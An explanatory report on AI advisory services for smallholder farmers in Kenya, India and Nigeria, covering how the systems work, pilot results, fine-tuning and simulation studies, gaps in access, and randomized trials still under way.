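An AI adviser for farmers usually combines a language model with a library of farming documents, a weather service, and software that converts between speech and text. Developers have measured how many people use these advisers, whether users like them, and how closely the answers match an expert's. There is much less evidence on whether the advisers increase farmers' harvests or incomes.

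### One question, from voice to voice

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) follows an example question through such a system. A bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, is waiting for late rains. She phones the service, asks in Swahili when to plant, and hears the answer five to eight seconds later.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
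|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Software turns the recording into Swahili text | It mishears a local word |
| Translation | Software puts the text into English | A crop name becomes something else |
| Sorting | The system labels the question as being about beans and needing a forecast | It misses a need that the farmer did not mention |
| Outside data | A weather service supplies the forecast | The forecast covers a wide area |
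| Retrieval | The system finds planting calendars and advice for beans in Kenya | No document covers her conditions |
| Answer | The language model writes a reply from the question, forecast and documents | It adds something untrue |
| Translation and speech | Software turns the reply into spoken Swahili | Units or technical terms confuse her |

An early error affects every later step. One system incorrectly transcribed a farmer's Hindi word for "mushroom", translated it as "mosquitoes" and searched for the wrong subject. Leading translation programs have also translated some spellings of the Hindi word for paddy rice as "money".

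The system's only local facts are the county the farmer names and the forecast from the weather service, though some services also look up a soil map or market prices. Embu runs from the wet slopes of Mount Kenya down to dry lowlands, so advice for the whole county may suit neither end. The farmer did not mention that the rains were late, and a forecast does not show how dry her soil already is. She also did not say whether she could afford more seed if the first planting failed.

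### Whose advice the farmer hears

Most of these services use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the system finds relevant passages in a chosen library and the language model writes its answer from them. The libraries that Collis and colleagues describe held between a few dozen and more than 100 sources, often manuals from international research centres, Kenya's national research institute and government agencies. Most good material was in English, and staff had to find the documents, negotiate access to some, check them and keep them up to date.

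Retrieval gives developers more control over the advice farmers get and lets them trace an answer to its source, but it can't make the source suit the farm. If developers had put the Kenyan ministry's old maize package into the retrieval library, the adviser could have reproduced it perfectly, and the average farmer in the Busia trials would still have lost money by following it.

### Five pilots in Kenya and Bihar

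*Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2025) is based on the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform, a set of pilots in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. According to the paper, the Gates Foundation gave $4 million over two years, and the German development agency GIZ ran the programme. The organisers chose four teams from 133 proposals, and a fifth joined at its own expense.

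| Pilot | Main organisations | How people use it |
|---|---|---|
| dynAg | Two international crop research centres, IRRI and CIMMYT | App and phone line in Bihar |
| Farmer.Chat | Digital Green | Messaging app at first, then its own Android app |
| Tech4Her | DeHaat, an Indian farm-technology company, and the consultancy Dalberg | Several channels, for women farmers and extension agents |
| Viamo's service | Viamo, with technology and farming partners | Phone line in Kenya and Bihar |
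| WhatsApp adviser | Opportunity International, DigiFarm and Gooey.ai | WhatsApp in Kenya |

The survey company 60 Decibels asked more than 800 farmers to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to recommend the service they had used. The *net promoter score* is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. The pilots averaged 60, while other digital services for farmers had scored 26 in Kenya and 40 in Bihar. Women gave higher scores than men.

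These farmers were unusually well educated, since 30 percent had a degree or other higher qualification. Even so, a third said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to find it difficult. A typical group of smallholders would probably have found it harder. Half of the farmers who had not acted on the advice said they lacked the money or could not get the inputs.

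The teams also tested several language models on 114 questions. Agronomists in Kenya and India chose some of the questions themselves and took others from nearly 29,000 that farmers had sent to the pilots. They rated the answers for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and whether a farmer could act on them. All the models scored very highly, with no statistically significant differences between them.

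The agronomists struggled to write difficult questions that had one right answer everywhere. The answer often depended on the previous crop, the fertilizer already in the field, or what the farmer could afford. A test that leaves out these facts can measure a model's knowledge of agronomy but shows little about whether its advice suits a particular farm.

When Collis and colleagues published in January 2026, the pilots had no results on yields or income, but several partners were preparing to measure them. The 2025 paper cites yields for another service, Virtual Agronomist, whose users reported 1.4 to 1.9 times the yields of non-users. Randomized trials of tailored advice without chatbots have found much smaller gains, between nothing and about 15 percent when farmers received only the advice. Much of the difference between Virtual Agronomist's users and non-users may have existed before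 the users signed up.

### What Farmer.Chat's developers measured

The most detailed published record comes from Farmer.Chat (also written FarmerChat), which Digital Green launched in Kenya in October 2023. Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues (2024) report in *Farmer.Chat* that the service had more than 15,000 users and 300,000 questions in four countries, though their country figures add up to about 276,000 questions. Kenya had 8,805 users, 46 percent of them women. The service has since grown to over a million users, according to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*.

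In the 2024 study, 35 percent of users asked nearly 80 percent of the questions. The people who said they gained most were often extension agents and lead farmers. One lead farmer said he now asked the app when he could not reach an extension officer. Because agents and lead farmers advise others, the service can help farmers who have no phone, but a mistake can also spread to a whole group.

Farmer.Chat answered about three-quarters of the questions it received. This figure counts replies, whether or not they were right. Singh and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the unanswered questions:

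- 66 percent needed information that was missing from the library.
- 23 percent were not about farming.
- 11 percent were about crops or livestock that the service did not cover.

About one question in six revealed a gap in the library, which staff could try to fill. Users can also rate an answer with a thumbs up or down or with stars, and add a comment. Staff read conversation logs to correct weak answers. Researchers rarely heard about farmers' problems this directly under Kenya's Training and Visit system. But users usually rate answers before the harvest, when they can't yet know how the advice affected it.

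GPT-4 also graded more than 20,000 questions for clarity, and the most active users wrote the clearest ones. "When is the time to plant corn?" received the top grade overall, although it left out the place, season and variety, which a good answer depends on. Another user's entire question, "Coffee spraying", also left out facts the adviser needed, but it received the lowest grade.

Many users did not know how to ask a follow-up question, so Digital Green added suggestions they could tap. At peak times, these made up more than 45 percent of interactions. The suggestions let a farmer ask for more information without typing, but the adviser still does not learn how much cash or labour she has. Collis and colleagues list asking farmers for missing information among the improvements language models still needed.

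Users in the interviews and focus groups were mostly positive. In one phone survey, 16 of 20 were satisfied or extremely satisfied. A woman whose cow had lumpy skin disease said the app had saved her a vet's fee. However, the researchers chose active users, including 199 focus-group members who had been sending at least two questions a week. People who had tried the service once and given up were therefore unlikely to be included.

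### Training a model on checked facts

One way to improve the answers is to train the model on advice that experts have checked. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) had local experts correct answers to 11,966 questions from farmers in Bihar. They then split these answers into about 110,000 short facts, such as how much urea to give rice 21 days after transplanting.

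They then fine-tuned a small model, GPT-4o Mini, to list the facts relevant to a question. *Fine-tuning* means further training on a narrower set of examples. A second model turned the list into a friendly reply with safety advice. The table compares the small model with its earlier version on questions that neither had seen in training.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the expert's facts that the model included | 26% | 50% |
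| Share of the model's facts that matched the expert's | 64% | 53% |

An expert's answer contained about nine facts, so the model went from giving two or three of them to giving four or five. In a separate comparison of 308 pairs of answers, agronomists preferred the fine-tuned model's answer 66 percent of the time.

Singh and colleagues accept the fall in the second figure because they consider a missing dose or safety warning more dangerous than a slightly imprecise addition. An unmatched fact may still be correct, so 53 percent does not mean that almost half of the advice was wrong. On 200 pesticide questions, the fine-tuned system contradicted the experts less often than the ordinary models did, but the counts were small, at about three and six.

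The fine-tuned model did worst on questions about when to harvest, especially for vegetables, because the right date depends on the variety and on weather and market conditions that change from week to week. The model's fixed training data does not include those changes.

The project rewards specific advice, but specific advice isn't necessarily tailored to the farmer. "Apply 120 kg of urea per hectare" is more useful than "apply fertilizer appropriately", but it is still general advice if every rice farmer in Bihar gets it. The project's seven signs of a specific answer include a named product, a quantity, a place and a time. None covers the product's price or whether the farmer can afford it. Fine-tuning can teach a model what usually works in Bihar, but the model gets information about a particular household only if someone supplies it in the conversation.

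### Testing advice on a simulated crop

Developers can also test a plan before any farmer follows it. In *Agri-SAGE*, Balasubramaniam, Charan and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to APSIM, a crop simulator. The language model reads local recommendations and research papers, then plans a whole season, including the sowing date, fertilizer and irrigation. APSIM simulates the crop's growth day by day and reports the yield and any shortage of water or nitrogen. The language model uses this report to revise the plan, up to four times.

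The researchers tested three planning methods for maize in Mandya, in the Indian state of Karnataka, using weather data from 2015 to 2024. The official recommendation gave an average simulated yield of 8,110 kilograms a hectare. The best method, which compared three plans before choosing one, averaged 9,262 kilograms, 14 percent more.

In the dry year of 2019, this method moved sowing from mid-June to 15 May, so the maize ripened before the worst of the drought. The maize yielded 8,825 kilograms, compared with 7,022 under the official plan. But the tests used past seasons, and the other two methods could revise a plan after the simulator had run the same year's weather, which a farmer cannot do before sowing. Balasubramaniam and colleagues say the effect of using real-time forecasts still needs study.

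Another method applied 5,000 kilograms of manure to each hectare and ploughed it in deeply. The simulated soil held more water, and the yield rose to 7,988 kilograms. A household would have to own or buy that much manure, move it to the field and find the labour to spread it. The system starts from local recommendations partly because their inputs should be affordable, but it aims for the highest yield without subtracting costs, so it could recommend a plan that grows more maize but loses money.

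Balasubramaniam and colleagues want to add costs and profit to the goal, and to test the plans in real fields. Adding costs and profit would help a lot if the developers also set limits on cash and labour. A simulator could then reject a plan that a household could not carry out, but somebody would have to ask the household about its limits.

### Farmers the services miss

A farmer cannot use any of these advisers if she has no phone, cannot afford data or speaks a language the software handles badly. In the Kenyan user studies, nearly all extension agents and lead farmers had smartphones, but some older farmers and women did not. In the pilots in Kenya and Bihar, phone lines proved indispensable for reaching people with basic phones or little schooling. But a phone line cannot show pictures, and the farmer has to remember what she hears.

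English, Hindi and Swahili worked fairly well in the pilots. For Gikuyu, also called Kikuyu, Digital Green and its partners collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and checked 76 hours of it. This gave them the best speech recognition then available for the language, but translation was much worse. Gikuyu has no standard spelling, and translation programs gave very different results depending on which accent marks the text used. Newer models have improved on some of the smaller languages, but not all.

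Early observations in *Testing AI advisory services* suggest that women benefit when other users help them get started. Women who took part in the pilots liked them more than men did, so access may be the greater obstacle. IFPRI's *Rethinking digital inclusion* calls low adoption "a predictable outcome of poor design", which is a useful correction because farmers are often blamed for ignoring an app.

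Counting registrations can hide this problem. The 2025 paper on the pilots cites a survey in which only about 27 percent of registered users of digital farm services in Kenya used the services repeatedly and saw a benefit.

### When the farmer cannot act on the answer

Pethe imagines a farmer who knows that her maize has fall armyworm but cannot afford the spray. Better speech recognition or diagnosis would not help her. The adviser would need to know the local price of the spray, how much she can spend, and whether a cheaper treatment exists. Asking about her budget could rule out the spray, but her maize would still have armyworm if no cheaper treatment worked.

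The survey of the pilots suggests that this problem is common, since half of the farmers who had not followed the advice blamed money or the supply of inputs. Some companies therefore combine advice with other services. GSMA's *Cultivating Climate Resilience for Farmers through Digital Technology* (2025) describes how Crop2Cash, in Nigeria, offers farmers advice, access to finance and a marketplace. In July 2024 Crop2Cash launched an AI phone line that farmers can use without a smartphone. IndiaAI's *FarmAdvice* reports that the company's voice service reaches 26,000 Nigerian farmers in local dialects.

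IFPRI's *Selling more rather than growing more* (2026) draws on Crop2Cash to study what farmers value from digital advice. As its title indicates, selling matters more to them than growing more, which challenges the assumption that they mainly want a bigger harvest. The invented fertilizer example shows why this makes economic sense. The farmer lost money on a bag of fertilizer because she sold her maize at 15 cents a kilogram. At 25 cents she would have made a profit, so finding a better buyer could have helped her more than improving the dose.

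But a company that earns money from loans or inputs has the same conflict of interest as a dealer who gives advice.

### Public services in India

India has one of the world's largest public extension systems, with about 200,000 agents, 731 local farm science centres and a network of call centres. Even so, Pethe reports that government agents reach only about 10 percent of farm households. State universities and agencies publish "packages of practices", which give the same advice to a whole climatic zone and change slowly. Weather units add advice during the season, but experts still write much of it by hand.

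The state of Odisha has gone furthest in reaching farmers by phone. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that its digital advisory service has reached 7 million farmers. Almost 10,000 extension workers in Odisha and Uttar Pradesh have received an AI version of this service, Ama Krushi. An extension worker who has seen the field can reject an unsuitable answer, but this approach helps only the farmers whom the workers meet.

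Smaller companies are building services for particular languages. IFPRI's *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (2026) describes a service from the start-up Farm Vaidya that answers questions by phone in Telugu. IFPRI advised the company on the project.

A government can also test a service while expanding it, as Odisha did. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) randomized the rollout of the state's digital service among 13,675 rice farmers. The trial evaluated the service as a whole, so it cannot show what an AI chatbot adds.

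### Trials of yields and income

As of early December 2026, no completed randomized trial of a farm chatbot appears to have reported effects on yields, profits or harm, but several trials are under way. In the AEA RCT Registry, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* describes a trial of Farmer.Chat in Kenya, and *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* describes another. Chamberlin and colleagues are running a trial in Nigeria of AI advice and information about risk.

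| Place | Villages | Main outcomes on the farm | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakuru, Kenya | 600 | Practices, yields, household income | Two seasons |
| Oromia, Ethiopia | 317 | Practices, productivity | June 2026 to December 2027 |
| Northern Nigeria | 240 | Fertilizer use, yield, income after input costs | Advice given in June 2026 |

The Kenyan and Ethiopian trials should show whether access to the adviser helps. All the farmers in the Nigerian trial can use the AI tool, so that trial will mainly show the effect of adding information about risk.

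A planned trial could show whether advice is enough without other services. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a pilot with Kenyan *agripreneurs*, local entrepreneurs who serve farmers. The pilot compares business as usual with a tool that offers advice and digital coordination. The full trial will add a third group that gets only advice.

Even if these services help farmers on average, they could still harm some of them. In the trial of an AI mentor for Kenyan businesses, the average effect was close to zero, but weaker businesses lost money. Researchers running farm trials could miss a similar result unless they analyze poorer farmers separately and record losses as well as average yields. The Ethiopian trial will at least track food security and food consumption, which could reveal some of the damage from a bad investment.

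### What supporters and sceptics want measured

Supporters argue that older digital services failed largely because they did not work in farmers' languages or answer their particular questions, and that AI can now do both. The World Bank notes that in many African countries, fewer than 10 percent of farmers use digital farm technology, after a decade and $1.5 billion of investment. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* cites a 2025 survey in which 73 percent of FarmerChat users had never used another digital advisory service and 70 percent applied FarmerChat's advice within 30 days.

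The first figure is the stronger argument, because for many farmers the alternative to an AI adviser is a neighbour, an input dealer or nobody at all, so an imperfect answer could still help. The second figure shows that farmers trusted the advice enough to act on it, but if the advice was bad, they would have been better off ignoring it.

Sceptics think that developers are building too much before finding out what helps. In IFPRI's *From Pilots to Proof* (2026), the researcher Pradhan complains that projects expand before anyone has evaluated them rigorously and often neglect markets, where farmers earn their money. Jones-Garcia, in *In the AI era, agricultural research needs better questions, not more tools*, argues that research institutes should help others understand farmers instead of building many apps. IFPRI's *Asking the right questions* warns that AI projects can overlook farmers'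 social and economic circumstances and the knowledge their communities already have.

These objections concern how developers build and test the services, and they do not settle whether AI advice can work. A cheap service needs only a small average benefit to repay its cost. Small trials would miss such a benefit, which strengthens the case for large ones.

Guidance published in May 2026 through CGIAR, the international network of agricultural research centres, recommends testing these tools at three levels (Kpodo, Jagannath R and colleagues, *Beyond the model*). Evaluators should check the language model's facts and reasoning, then whether the whole service is useful and easy to use, and finally how its operators manage risk and involve human experts. For example, testing only the model's answers would not have shown that farmers using one app could not find the price and language options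 because they tapped the labels instead of the icons beside them.

Kpodo and colleagues also want access, trust, adoption and control over decisions reported separately for women and other groups, which would show if a service works well only for educated men. But their suggested measures do not include yield, profit or losses. Under Training and Visit in Kenya, most farmers approved of the advice but fewer than half had applied it. An evaluator using Kpodo and colleagues' measures would notice that gap, but would still have to return after the harvest to learn whether the farmers who took the advice were better off.
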